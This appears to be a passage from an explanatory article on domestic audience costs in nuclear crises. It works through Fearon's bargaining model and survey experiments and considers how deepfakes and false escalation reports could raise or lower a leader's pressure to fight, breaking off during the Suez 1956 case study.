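# Synthetic Media, Domestic Audience Costs and Escalation Pressure in Nuclear Crises

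## What audience costs are and how fabricated content could change them

An audience cost is the domestic political penalty a leader suffers for making a public threat or commitment and then not carrying it out. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain why anyone believes a threat of war. Making a threat carries no penalty in itself, but a prime minister who promises on television to answer an attack and then does nothing may lose votes, allies in parliament or the confidence of the army. Cheap tools for fabricating images, voices and video complicate this explanation. In a crisis between states with nuclear weapons, fabricated content might increase the penalty for backing down, or create one for a leader who never promised anything, though it might also have very little effect.

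A nuclear crisis is a confrontation between nuclear-armed states in which at least one government sees a real chance of war. It does not require a nuclear threat, and the usual fear is that a smaller fight will escalate. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) borrows a definition from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, under which a conflict escalates when its intensity or scope passes a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. Because thresholds depend on people's judgement, one side can cross the other's without meaning to, which Johnson calls inadvertent escalation. A false report could also lead millions of people to believe the enemy has crossed a threshold when nothing has happened.

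Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text made or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic audio or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. In *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) describe the method then in use, the generative adversarial network, in which one program produces fakes, a second tries to tell them from real recordings, and the first improves until the second can no longer detect its fakes. They estimated that a competent programmer needed open-source code, footage of a stand-in speaker, a voice recording and photograph of the target, and computers costing perhaps $10,000. Newer generators have removed most of that work. *AI and more shaping Gulf war perceptions in Europe* (2026), from EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, describes an "unprecedented flood" of AI-generated videos about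 the war in Iran.

Recycled footage is genuine or video-game footage that people pass off as showing the current crisis, and it requires no AI. Like synthetic media, it can carry a false escalation claim, meaning a false report that one side has attacked, advanced, suffered a major loss or prepared nuclear or radiological weapons.

### Fearon's model of a crisis

The modern theory of audience costs starts with *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), in which the political scientist James Fearon modelled a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest over who can hold out longest. Two leaders dispute a prize, such as a strip of territory. At every moment each can attack, back down or escalate, where escalating means holding out in public a little longer. If either attacks, there is a war, and each side gets its own value for war, w, which is negative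 because both leaders would do better to stay out of the dispute than to fight over it. If one leader backs down at time t, the rival takes the prize and the leader who backed down gets −a(t), where a(t) is the audience cost. This cost grows for as long as the public confrontation lasts.

Backing down hurts the leader less than war as long as −a(t) is greater than w. Lock-in is the point at which −a(t) falls below w and the leader will fight rather than concede.

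Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, restates the game with audience costs that grow linearly, which makes it easy to work through with numbers. As an illustration, suppose war is worth −30 to each of two countries, A and B. The cost of backing down grows by 2.5 points a day for A's leader and 2 points a day for B's, so A's leader reaches lock-in after day 12 and B's after day 15. If the crisis reaches day 12, A will no longer concede, and B's leader will concede (−24) rather than fight (−30). B's leader can foresee this at the start, when conceding carries no audience cost, and so concedes immediately. A wins the territory without fighting because its public is quicker to anger.

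As in real crises, each leader in Fearon's model knows its own value for war but can only guess at the rival's. This uncertainty is why crises last. Leaders who dread war tend to back down early, while the domestic penalty for doing so is still small, so a leader still holding out after a week is more likely to be willing to fight. Fearon also finds that once a crisis has begun, the publicly known balance of military power and interests has no direct effect on who backs down. The side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down.

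Özyurt shows that this advantage can reverse. In the model, each leader might be the sort who never backs down, and the rival cannot tell. An ordinary leader bluffs for a while and quits at an unpredictable moment. In equilibrium, leader i quits at the rate c/(v + ct), where v is the value of the prize, c is the speed at which the *rival's* costs grow, and t is the time elapsed. The rival's costs appear in the formula because i has to quit just often enough to make waiting worthwhile for the rival. The leader with the slower-growing costs therefore quits at the higher rate, which makes that leader look more convincing with each day of not quitting. If both leaders are already known to be stubborn, or the prize is small compared with the cost of war, this gain in reputation can outweigh the rival's faster-growing audience costs. A higher level of audience costs always helps a leader in Özyurt's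 model, but faster growth may not.

Fearon assumed, rather than derived, that audience costs rise during a crisis. In *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, Branislav Slantchev lists five premises behind Fearon's conclusion: backing down costs the leader something beyond the prize itself, that cost grows as the crisis escalates, it can grow until the leader prefers war, leaders have no other means of coercion, and a threat does not make it harder for the opponent to concede. Some of these are doubtful. Slantchev thinks leaders can rarely raise the cost enough to lock themselves in, and Fearon's own history contradicts the last premise, since public British troop movements in 1755 made it harder for the French as well as the British to back down.

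To explain why a public would punish a leader who backs down, Fearon pointed to domestic opponents who deplore a loss of credibility, face or honour. Later scholars divided the penalty into two parts. An inconsistency cost is punishment for the gap between words and deeds, while a belligerence cost is punishment, by people who opposed the threat, for having threatened force in the first place. Survey experiments can measure such reactions by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a scenario and comparing their answers. *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) reports that Americans rate a president who makes an empty threat lower than one who stays out altogether. Lock-in, however, depends on how the public rates backing down compared with fighting, and people can strongly dislike an empty threat but dislike a war more.

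### Costs the rival can see and costs it cannot

An audience cost that the rival can see may prevent a war. It gives leaders who do not intend to fight a reason not to threaten, so the remaining threats are more believable and the rival can concede before either side reaches lock-in. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, calls this tying hands and contrasts it with sinking costs, such as paying to mobilise troops. Slantchev points out in *Military Threats* that money already spent lowers the leader's payoff equally whether the leader fights or gives in, so it does not affect the final choice between them. Tying hands does affect that choice, because the leader incurs the audience cost only by giving in.

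Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco tried to estimate the overall effect of audience costs on conflict in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018). They found that a country with higher audience costs starts more disputes because it expects its opponents to back down, and that opponents start fewer disputes with it. They concluded that, on balance, larger audience costs would mean more peace worldwide.

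The peaceful half of that result depends on the rival knowing that the leader could be punished for backing down. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, sets out three conditions for audience costs to signal resolve. Some domestic group must be able and willing to coordinate against the leader, that group must think backing down after a threat is worse than conceding without one, and outsiders must be able to observe that punishment is possible. The group can be a junta or a politburo instead of an electorate, as when party colleagues removed the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. The third condition requires only that foreign governments know somebody could remove the leader, not that they follow the polls.

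Fabricated content can fail even that modest test. A government may know that its rival faces an election and have allowed for it. It is much harder to judge how much extra anger a fake clip has caused in the past six hours, especially if the government's own officials know the clip is false and assume everyone else does too. The extra cost brings the rival's leader closer to lock-in, but the government learns nothing from it. Slantchev describes the same danger for an army that burns the bridge behind it. The tactic works by making the enemy choose between certain war and retreat, so if the enemy doesn't notice the fire, the result can be disastrous for both sides.

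### How much a fake would have to change

In the example of countries A and B, again with illustrative numbers, war on day 10 is worth −30 to B's leader and backing down is worth −20, so B's leader will back down. Then a fabricated video that appears to show A's soldiers killing prisoners spreads in B and adds 15 to the cost of backing down. Backing down is now worth −35, which is worse than war, so B's leader fights.

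A's leader could still have conceded on day 10 for a payoff of −25, which is better than war, but does not know about the extra 15, expects B to concede within two days, and waits. On day 12 A also reaches lock-in, and the two states go to war even though both leaders preferred a concession to war.

In that example, the whole public believes the video. Suppose instead that 40% do, and that half of those later accept a correction. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of believers, the video adds 15 × 0.4 × 0.5, which is 3. Backing down is then worth −23 and war is still worth −30, so the leader concedes, as they would have without the video. To make backing down worse than war for this leader, the video has to add more than 10 points, so more than two-thirds of the public would have to believe it when the leader decides.

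The same 3 points would be enough, however, for a leader who already stood at −28, so a weak fake late in a crisis may have an effect that a strong one could not have had at the start. The decision also depends on the cost the leader *expects*. If aides who have spent the night reading angry posts report that 80% of the country believes the video, the leader expects an extra cost of 12, values backing down at −32, and fights to avoid a penalty that would never have come. A correction can prevent this only if it arrives before the leader decides.

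Fabricated content can also change how a leader values war. A false report that the enemy's air force has collapsed makes war look better than −30, so a leader may fight even though conceding looks no worse than before. Content that embarrasses the leader equally in war and in retreat lowers both values by the same amount, like a sunk cost. For this reason, much vicious material probably has no effect on the decision.

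### Four routes from false content to escalation

False content could push a leader towards escalation in four ways, which differ in what the leader has actually said and who has to believe the falsehood.

In the case closest to Fearon's model, the leader has made a real commitment and false content raises the audience cost of abandoning it. For example, if a prime minister has promised to respond to any further attack, fabricated reports of atrocities or of crowds demanding revenge make the promise harder to drop. The rival heard the promise, so it at least knows that some cost exists, though it may misjudge how much.

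A forger can also invent the commitment. For example, a deepfake could show a prime minister vowing to strike within a day. If no strike followed, people who believed the video would think the prime minister had backed down. But the supposed speaker can deny making the threat. When a forged video in March 2022 showed President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainians to surrender, his office disowned it immediately and had warned of such a fake before the war, as Byman and colleagues recount. Denial is harder for a leader whose supporters liked the forged threat, since it can sound like a retreat. A forger may do better to fake a threat from the rival's leader, which the leader at home has no authority to disown. *A Preference for War*, an article in *International Studies Quarterly*, finds that aggressive rhetoric from a foreign leader raises the approval a leader can expect from fighting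 and lowers the value of compromise.

A false claim of escalation can put pressure on a leader who has made no threat or promise. If people believe that the enemy has bombed a city, a leader who does nothing faces an inaction cost, the penalty for not answering a perceived attack or insult. Slantchev brings this into audience cost theory by arguing that the costs can arise without a broken promise. A public that grows more belligerent during a crisis will punish a leader for acting against what it takes to be the national interest. As with a broken promise, the leader in the model fights once the penalty exceeds the cost of war.

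Slantchev's example is India in 1962. Jawaharlal Nehru had kept the border negotiations with China secret for years, until the opposition forced him to publish the letters. After the outcry, his government refused the concessions China wanted. China judged that he was committed to conceding nothing, and attacked. Although the letters were genuine, the case shows that public anger can prevent a settlement and that a rival who *does* see the constraint may respond by striking. Johnson imagines a fabricated equivalent, in which a third party spreads false news of a nuclear detonation, troop movements or missiles leaving their garrison. Such claims are easy to fake because the forger has no voice to imitate and can often reuse old footage.

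The last route bypasses the public. A false report reaches an intelligence analyst, a duty officer or the leader, and changes what they think the enemy is doing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published three hypothetical scenarios by the security scholar Herbert Lin, in which AI-generated material shapes perceptions, contaminates intelligence and disturbs the signals that nuclear states send one another. Byman and colleagues add forged orders from commanders. The danger is that someone acts on false information, perhaps within minutes, and audience costs play no part in that decision. This route can still overlap with public pressure. Johnson worries about populist leaders who get their information from social media and treat it as an accurate measure of public opinion, because one false post could mislead them about both the enemy and their own voters.

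### False content that makes it easier to stop

A leader faces a lower audience cost for backing down when the public does not see it as backing down. Leaders knew this long before AI, and Slantchev notes that they blur the end of a crisis so that nobody can say whether they conceded anything. False content can also create a face-saving exit, which is a way to stop escalating that a leader can present at home as success or prudence. For example, if people in country B wrongly believe that their air force has shot down ten enemy aircraft, B's leader can announce that honour is satisfied and accept a ceasefire. In the numbers used above, the audience cost of backing down might then be 5 instead of 20.

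Doubt about true evidence can serve the same purpose as belief in false evidence. The liar's dividend, a term Byman and colleagues take from the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, is the benefit of being able to dismiss true evidence as fake once people know that convincing fakes exist. A government that has lost aircraft can call pictures of the wreckage a deepfake, and if enough of its citizens believe it, it will not have to answer to them for failing to retaliate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research institute, says that all the warring parties in the 2026 conflict with Iran have exploited such doubt. Carnegie is rightly concerned about governments that deny abuses, but a lie that hides a loss may also lower the inaction cost of that loss.

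How much these effects calm a crisis depends on who sees the content. A fabricated victory that gives one leader an exit also depicts the other country's humiliation. Clips cross borders in minutes, so it may create a new inaction cost for the other leader. A public that thinks it is winning may also ask why its leader wants to stop. Not every state can use the liar's dividend, either. The Carnegie Endowment observes that people more readily dismiss what a state with a record of deception tells them in moments of real danger, and such a state will struggle to convince people that a false report is false.

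Fabricated content in the news might weaken audience costs. In a model of how citizens judge policy, Slantchev finds that democratic leaders can generate audience costs only if the media are free from political manipulation. Citizens who cannot tell whether their leader kept a promise cannot punish the leader for breaking it. Leaders could then back down more easily, but their public threats would also be less credible, and a rival who no longer believes them may push harder.

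### From a false post to a decision

False content can cause escalation through public opinion only if five things happen in order. People whose opinion matters to the leader must see it (exposure), accept it as true (belief) and want a harder response because of it (demand). The leader must then notice that demand, or think it exists (perception), and do something they would not otherwise have done (action).

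All five links apply both to false content that raises the audience cost of a real commitment and to false claims of escalation. A forged commitment requires more at the second link, because people must keep believing that the leader said the words even after the leader denies it. A false report that goes straight to officials requires only exposure, belief and action, and may involve only three or four people. This is the shortest chain, but the report must get past trained staff, who can often check it against other sources, such as radar or a telephone call.

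View and share counts measure only exposure. *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (Potter and Baum, 2010) treats communication between leaders and the public as the element missing from audience-cost theory, and exposure and perception are both part of that communication. Perception does not necessarily lead to demand for retaliation. Someone who believes that the enemy has hit a nuclear site may want revenge, or may want the fighting to end that night.

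There is some direct evidence that politicians anticipate audience costs. In 2006, Tomz and three students interviewed members of the British House of Commons and presented 47 of them with a hypothetical crisis. Of those who read that the prime minister had made an empty threat, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of those who read that the prime minister had stayed out. The small sample leaves the size of this gap uncertain. The scenario also did not involve fabricated content, and a leader who knows that voters are angry about a fake might expect their anger to fade.

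Action is the hardest link to establish. Leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid making threats they fear having to keep, and this selection effect hides audience costs from historians. It is just as easy to overestimate the influence of audience costs. Johnson writes that false and doctored images inflamed the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan and promoted calls for retaliation. This covers exposure and demand but does not show that either government acted differently because of them. A leader who had already decided to strike has good reason to cite public anger afterwards.

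## Survey experiments on leaders who make threats and back down

Survey experiments randomly assign some respondents to read about a leader who backs down, which avoids the selection effect that hides audience costs in the historical record. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) presented the first direct evidence of audience costs from a survey experiment, and most later experiments adapt its scenario.

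### Measuring the cost by subtraction

Tomz recruited respondents through Knowledge Networks, a company that surveys a representative sample of American adults online. Respondents read that a foreign country had sent its army into a neighbouring one. Some then read that the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president threatened to push the invader out but backed down when the invasion continued. Everyone then rated how the president had handled the situation.

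The invader gets its way in both stories, so the difference between the two ratings shows what the abandoned threat did to the president's standing:

audience cost = approval of staying out − approval of threatening and backing down

Tomz put the cost at 16 percentage points. He randomly varied the invader's type of government, motive and strength, and the American interests at stake, and the cost appeared across a wide range of these conditions. It also appeared throughout the population but was larger among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy and whose anger a leader is most likely to notice.

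Some respondents read about a president who only made a verbal threat before backing down, and others about one who also made a show of force or used limited force. The political cost of backing down rose with the level of escalation, but mostly after shooting had started. Trager and Vavreck point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011) that adding a military display to a verbal threat made no detectable difference. This fits poorly with Fearon's model, in which the cost has to grow before anyone fights.

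Tomz also asked people why they disapproved. According to the summary in *Backing Out or Backing In* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), 72% objected that the president had said one thing and done another. The figure falls to 61% without those who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation. Most respondents worried about the country's reputation for resolve, and a minority simply thought leaders should be honest.

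### Backing down compared with fighting

In late 2006, Trager and Vavreck ran an experiment with 10,400 Americans to test whether presidents can control the size of the audience cost by their choice of words. Participants read that a foreign government had massed troops on a smaller neighbour's border and later invaded. When the president had said the United States would stay out, 40% approved. Approval was 25% when the president had said the country "will not tolerate" the invasion and then did nothing, and 16% when the president had said the American military would protect the smaller country and then did nothing. The audience cost was therefore 15 points for the vague threat and 24 for the specific one.

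These figures depend on whether one measures the fall in approval or the rise in disapproval. Many respondents neither approved nor disapproved, and an empty threat moved some of them to disapproval. Measured as a rise in disapproval, the two audience costs are 21 and 36 points.

Tomz's design had no group in which the president fought, so it could not test lock-in. Trager and Vavreck added such groups in October 2008, in a second experiment with 2,500 people. Approval was 35% for a president who stayed out and 24% for one who made a specific threat and backed down. It was 40% for a president who carried out the threat, fought for a year, lost more than 4,000 troops and failed to dislodge the invader, and 55% for one who won with the same losses. On approval alone, a president who has made a specific threat does 16 points better by fighting and losing than by backing down.

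That is the clearest experimental support for lock-in, but respondents read about the 4,000 deaths in a single sentence and did not live through the year of fighting. The result also varied with the president's party. A Republican president had 34% approval after either losing the war or staying out, while a Democrat had 47% after losing and 37% after staying out. Trager and Vavreck argue that voters expect Republicans to be readier to fight, and so are quicker to blame them for an unnecessary war.

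These scenarios also did not mention the invader having nuclear weapons. In a British experiment published in 2013, Davies and Johns compared different kinds of crisis and found that respondents did not punish an inconsistent prime minister in a nuclear confrontation. *Public Support for Economic and Military Coercion and Audience Costs* cites that result and reports a December 2011 experiment that may help explain it. 657 American adults read that Kazakhstan had invaded Uzbekistan. Half read that a Kazakh victory would severely threaten American security, and half that it would pose no threat. The president threatened either sanctions or military intervention, and then either followed through or did not.

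When American security was not at stake, only half of the respondents approved of a president who kept a promise to send troops, and they did not punish one who broke it. But they punished a president who threatened sanctions, a measure they liked, and then failed to impose them. People seem to mind a broken threat mainly when they wanted the leader to carry it out. A nuclear crisis could raise or lower the penalty for backing down, because the danger gives the public a reason to want action and a much stronger reason than usual to want restraint.

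### Separating the threat from the retreat

Tomz's subtraction compares two leaders who differ in more than consistency. One of them threatened force and the other did not, so a respondent who dislikes threats will mark the first leader down whatever happens next. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the two reactions by including a leader who makes the threat and carries it out. If S is the average rating for staying out, F the rating for threatening and then fighting, and B the rating for threatening and then backing down, then

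B − S = (F − S) + (B − F)

The first bracket measures the belligerence cost and the second the inconsistency cost. In Kertzer and Brutger's American sample, these were −0.56 and −0.80, for a total of −1.36 points on a seven-point scale. About two-fifths of what earlier researchers would have counted as punishment for breaking a promise was therefore punishment for belligerence. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the older experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency.

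The first bracket measures reactions to war as well as to threats, because the leader in F both threatened war and fought it. A respondent who objected to the war but not the threat would also lower F's score. If F is instead higher than S, the public thinks less of a leader who stayed out than of one who fought, even though the leader who stayed out broke no promise. This is close to an inaction cost, and it applies to leaders who face a false claim of escalation without having threatened anybody.

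The size and even the direction of the audience-cost effect depend on the country. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, published in the *American Political Science Review*, reports a replication of four international relations (IR) experiments in seven democracies. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to their hypotheses and analysis beforehand, and surveyed roughly 3,000 people in each country in early 2023. The table gives the audience-cost results in points on the seven-point scale.

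| Sample | Fighting v staying out (F − S) | Backing down v fighting (B − F) | Backing down v staying out (B − S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −0.07 | −0.79 | −0.87 |
| Germany | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| India | +0.53 | −0.82 | −0.29 |
| Israel | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Japan | +0.08 | −0.73 | −0.65 |
| Nigeria | +1.44 | −1.96 | −0.52 |
| United States | +0.38 | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| All seven | +0.19 | −0.85 | −0.66 |
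| Original US study | −0.56 | −0.80 | −1.36 |

The audience cost in the last column is negative in every country, so the basic finding holds outside the United States, though the pooled effect is about half the size of the original. India's audience cost is the smallest, at −0.29, but the two columns before it suggest that an Indian prime minister still could not bluff freely. Indian respondents punished the broken threat about as much as the average for all seven countries (−0.82 against −0.85). The audience cost is small because they also marked down the leader who stayed out, by half a point compared with one who fought.

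For a prime minister who has already made a threat, the relevant difference is between backing down and fighting (0.82). For one who has made no threat, it is between staying out and fighting (0.53). German respondents, by contrast, preferred the leader who stayed out.

Much of the variation is related to how hawkish people are. The researchers scored each respondent's hawkishness, h, from 1 to 5. Across the seven countries, the estimated effect of threatening and fighting, compared with staying out, was −0.80 + 0.34h. The effect of backing down instead of fighting was −0.15 − 0.24h. For the most dovish respondents (h = 1), these effects are −0.46 and −0.39, so these respondents dislike the war and mildly dislike the retreat. For the most hawkish (h = 5), the effects are +0.90 and −1.35. Respondents switch from punishing force to rewarding it at a hawkishness score of about 2.4. The Indian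 sample averaged 3.5, the highest of the seven.

Hawkishness does not fully explain the results. Israelis were fairly hawkish but still punished the leader who fought, perhaps because they saw little reason to join a distant dispute when their own country had enough security problems. Americans disliked the use of force in the original study but favoured it in 2023. The researchers suspect that the war in Ukraine had changed how Americans read a story about one country invading its neighbour, but they have no proof. If they are right, current events can change even whether the public approves or disapproves of using force.

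The Indian figures need careful interpretation. The respondents came from an online panel and had an average age of 36, and the share with a university education was about 44 percentage points higher than in the American sample. The story did not involve Pakistan or an attack on India. Indian respondents also rated their leader highly whatever the leader did. The published averages imply a rating of about 5.0 out of 7 for the Indian prime minister who backed down, compared with about 3.6 for the German chancellor. A leader who starts with that much goodwill can incur an audience cost and remain popular.

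*Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (2020) reports experiments with 5,375 adults in China, where empty threats also damaged the government's standing. In *An Experiment on Political Polarization and Audience Costs*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf surveyed Americans during the 2016 presidential transition and found that Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs.

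### Promises to stay out, and reasons for changing course

If people dislike inconsistency for its own sake, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Levy and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2014 with 2,226 Americans, whom they recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The sample was younger, more male and better educated than the country as a whole. Respondents read Tomz's story of an invasion in one of six versions:

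| What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Promised to stay out, stayed out | 51% |
| Threatened, backed down | 29% |
| Threatened, backed down after new information | 65% |
| Threatened, went in | 53% |
| Promised to stay out, went in | 41% |
| Promised to stay out, went in after new information | 51% |

Approval was 22 points lower when a president backed out of a threat (29%, compared with 51%). Levy and colleagues use "backing in" for the opposite reversal, in which a president promises not to fight and then does. Approval of that president was 12 points lower than approval of one who had threatened to fight and did so (41%, compared with 53%). This smaller penalty may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in July and August 2021, in which the public still punished the president who backed out but no longer punished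 the one who backed in.

This puts leaders who promise restraint in a weak position. A prime minister who publicly says "we will not escalate" faces little public pressure to keep that promise. After a false report of an enemy attack, the prime minister can drop it with much less public backlash than another leader would face for dropping a threat.

The most striking figure in the table is the 65% for a president who backs down after receiving new information. Levendusky and Horowitz tested the same excuse in 2012. As Levy and colleagues report their data, approval was 39% for a president who backed down citing new information and 33% for one who never got involved, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the 2014 experiment, the same gap was 14 points, clearly more than chance. The president who backed down because of new information was also 12 points more popular than one who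 carried out the threat and went to war, which is the reverse of lock-in.

The reason was strong because it combined two claims. Respondents read that the president had new information suggesting that involvement was not in America's interest, and also that military experts agreed. Levy and colleagues tested the claims separately in a follow-up survey. Each reduced the audience cost on its own, and the new information reduced it slightly more than the experts' agreement did. The combined reason also helped a president who backed out much more than one who "backed in" by going to war after promising to stay out, raising approval by 36 points and 10 points respectively. This may be because people already assume that a president who goes to war despite such a promise must have learned something new. Levy and colleagues asked respondents who had read nothing about new information whether they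 thought the president had received some. The share who said it was likely was 8 percentage points higher in the "backing in" group than in the "backing out" group.

Trager and Vavreck found that an explanation citing no new facts did not reduce the audience cost. In the version they gave to some respondents, the president backed down, said that using the military was not in American interests at this time, and promised to use diplomatic pressure instead. Differences in wording and sample could account for part of the contrast with Levy and colleagues' result, but the two results together suggest that people want evidence that the situation has changed before they forgive a retreat.

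A leader can also retreat partway, for example by imposing sanctions after threatening force, which Erik Lin-Greenberg calls "backing up". *Backing up, not backing down* (2019) argues that such substitution mitigates audience costs, and notes that earlier experiments compared a threat with no action at all, although real leaders often do something in between. The 2011 experiment with the Kazakh invasion suggests why a substitute might satisfy people. In the crisis that did not threaten American security, 71% approved of a president who threatened sanctions and imposed them, compared with 50% for one who threatened force and used it. However, the first president had threatened only sanctions, so the figures show that people preferred the milder measure but not how they would react to it after a threat of force.

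In a nuclear crisis, the most practical way to back down from a threat may be to substitute a milder response. A government that has promised to punish an attack can suspend a treaty, expel diplomats or strike an empty building, and its supporters may count that as a response. False content could make them less satisfied with the substitute by exaggerating the harm done by the attack. Someone who would accept sanctions after a border skirmish would think them too weak if they believed the enemy had bombed a city.

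### Competence

William Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis doubt that these experiments measure concern for reputation. They think people mostly judge a leader's competence, meaning the ability to bring about the result people wanted or expected. A respondent who reads only that the president backed down has to guess why, and may guess that the president blundered. Nomikos (2019) reports in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* that perceived incompetence accounted for a 28% drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did.

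One survey experiment also asked Americans to judge foreign leaders who made empty threats. Respondents disapproved of these leaders too, even though their own country's honour was not at stake. Nomikos takes this as a sign that people dislike inconsistent politicians in general, so the standard experiment would find an audience cost even if respondents didn't care about their country's credibility. This is a good objection to Tomz's account of why people punish empty threats, but it matters less to a leader facing an election, who loses approval whatever the reason.

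In another version of the experiment, respondents learned whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When the advisers expected success, approval of a president who stayed out fell closer to approval of one who threatened to intervene and backed down, so the measured audience cost shrank. False reports of easy victories could have the same effect, increasing the pressure to fight while reducing the audience cost as Tomz measures it.

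### What the other side's public expects

An audience cost can deter only if the adversary knows about it. For *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) surveyed 1,404 Americans in October 2025. Respondents read about a Country A that objected to an American military base in neighbouring Country B. In some versions Country A's leader threatened to remove the base by force, which made the respondents' own country the target, and in others the leader made no threat. Country A then did nothing in either case. Respondents judged whether the people of Country A would approve of how their leader had handled the situation.

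Respondents expected an empty threat to lower the leader's approval at home by 28.6 percentage points. The expected drop was 27.1 points when Country A was a democracy and 30.0 when it was a dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before they learned that Country A had done nothing, respondents were also more likely to expect an attack if its leader had made the threat, by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship.

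Ordinary people in the rival country therefore do expect a leader to lose support at home after an empty threat. This supports an assumption that historians have questioned, although a government might reason differently from the public. However, respondents gave almost the same estimate for a dictator as for an elected leader, which suggests that they applied a general rule about people who break their word and made little allowance for Country A's politics. Observers who reason this way would expect some audience cost after any public threat, but would probably not notice if a fake video doubled that cost overnight.

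### A leader who says the report was fake

None of these experiments varied whether the report that set off the crisis was true. Respondents read that an invasion had taken place and had no reason to doubt it. The groups that read about new information come closest to testing this, because their leader gives up a threat on the grounds that the facts are different from what people had thought.

Suppose that a prime minister has promised to strike if the enemy attacks again. A video appears to show such an attack, and after some hours the prime minister announces that it is a fake and that there will be no strike. Citizens who accept this have no broken promise to punish, since the attack that would have triggered the strike never happened. The best available guess at their reaction is the 65% approval that Levy and colleagues found for a president who backed down after new information. Citizens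 who still believe the video see a leader who made a threat and lost their nerve, and for them the best guess is 29%. If a share p of the public accepts the explanation, overall approval is

65p + 29(1 − p) = 29 + 36p

Going to war earned 53% approval in the same experiment, so the prime minister would be more popular for holding back only if p is above two-thirds. If half the public were persuaded, holding back would earn 47%, and fighting over an attack that never happened would be more popular. These figures come from an American sample reading about a war between other countries, so they indicate how much persuasion a leader might need but don't forecast how the public would react in India or Pakistan.

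Whether a leader could persuade two-thirds of the public depends partly on who supports the claim. Levy and colleagues' respondents read that the information existed and that military experts drew the same conclusion. A prime minister who merely calls the video fake is closer to the president in Trager and Vavreck's version, who gained nothing by explaining the retreat. Support from political opponents could help some leaders more than others. In Trager and Vavreck's first experiment, Republican backing in Congress raised approval of a Democratic president who stayed out by 9 points, while Democratic backing raised approval of a Republican who did the same by only 2. By the same logic, a leader with a dovish reputation would gain most if a hawkish rival confirmed that the attack was invented.

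The timing of the threat also matters. If the prime minister had made it before the video appeared, exposing the fake would look like good judgement. A leader who threatened war because they believed the video would have to admit to having been fooled. Nomikos and Sambanis's results suggest that the public would punish that mistake as incompetence, even if everyone agreed that calling off the strike was right.

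New information can also help a leader who wants to fight. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, it removed nearly all of the penalty for going to war after promising to stay out, and the remaining 2-point gap could easily be due to chance. A false report of an enemy attack could serve as that information for as long as people believed it. Respondents could not check what the president had learned, so a leader could also get the same 36-point gain by calling a *real* attack fake to avoid responding to it.

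The experiments provide less evidence about leaders who made no threat. Their closest measure is the gap between staying out and fighting, which was 2 points in Levy and colleagues' sample. In Trager and Vavreck's second experiment, a president who made a threat and then fought did 5 points better after losing the war, and 20 points better after winning it, than one who stayed out. All these figures concern the invasion of a third country. People who believe the enemy has just killed their own soldiers would probably be much less patient with a leader who did nothing.

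The wording of an invented threat would matter. In Trager and Vavreck's experiment, the penalty for backing down was 9 points larger after a specific promise than after a vague one, so a forger might gain by turning a leader's real but vague warning into a promise to send troops. The 9-point difference assumes that everybody believes the leader made the promise. If only a third of the public still believed it after the leader's denial, the forgery would add about 3 points to the penalty.

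## Historical studies that found little sign of audience costs

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any sign of them. They also doubt that we can learn much about real politics from Tomz's 16-point approval gap. This is partly because respondents in a survey experiment read about a leader's promise and its abandonment within a few sentences, while voters in a real crisis may hear about them weeks apart, among much other news, from politicians with strong reasons to describe them differently.

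### Looking for a leader punished for bluffing

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard searched a catalogue of international crises by Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld for cases in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state. They graded the American cases by how clear the threat was and whether the president also moved or used forces, and surveyed other democracies' crises less formally. They then chose the cases most favourable to audience-cost theory, in which a leader had issued a plain ultimatum or there were signs that domestic politics had trapped a leader, such as public talk of national honour or officials who privately feared punishment for a retreat. They studied four closely: Suez in 1956, the war between India and China in 1962, the Cuban missile crisis of the same year, and the Iran hostage crisis that began in 1979.

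The most convincing evidence of audience costs would have been a case in which voters opposed military action but still punished a leader for threatening it and then backing down. Since they never wanted the war, their anger would have to be about the broken threat. Snyder and Borghard found no clear case of this. They had to judge from polls, parliamentary debates and newspapers whether publics that wanted to fight from the start resented the leader's inconsistency or simply the policy.

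The test is demanding because a hawkish public can resent both the retreat and the broken promise, which would make a real inconsistency cost almost impossible to detect.

### The Suez ultimatum

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, which a British and French company had been running. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, and his French counterpart, Guy Mollet, decided to take it back, by force if necessary, and the French secretly invited Israel to invade Egypt to provide a pretext. Israel attacked on 29 October. Britain and France then gave both armies 12 hours to withdraw ten miles from the canal and told Egypt to let British and French troops occupy positions along it. They threatened to intervene with whatever strength was needed if either country refused.

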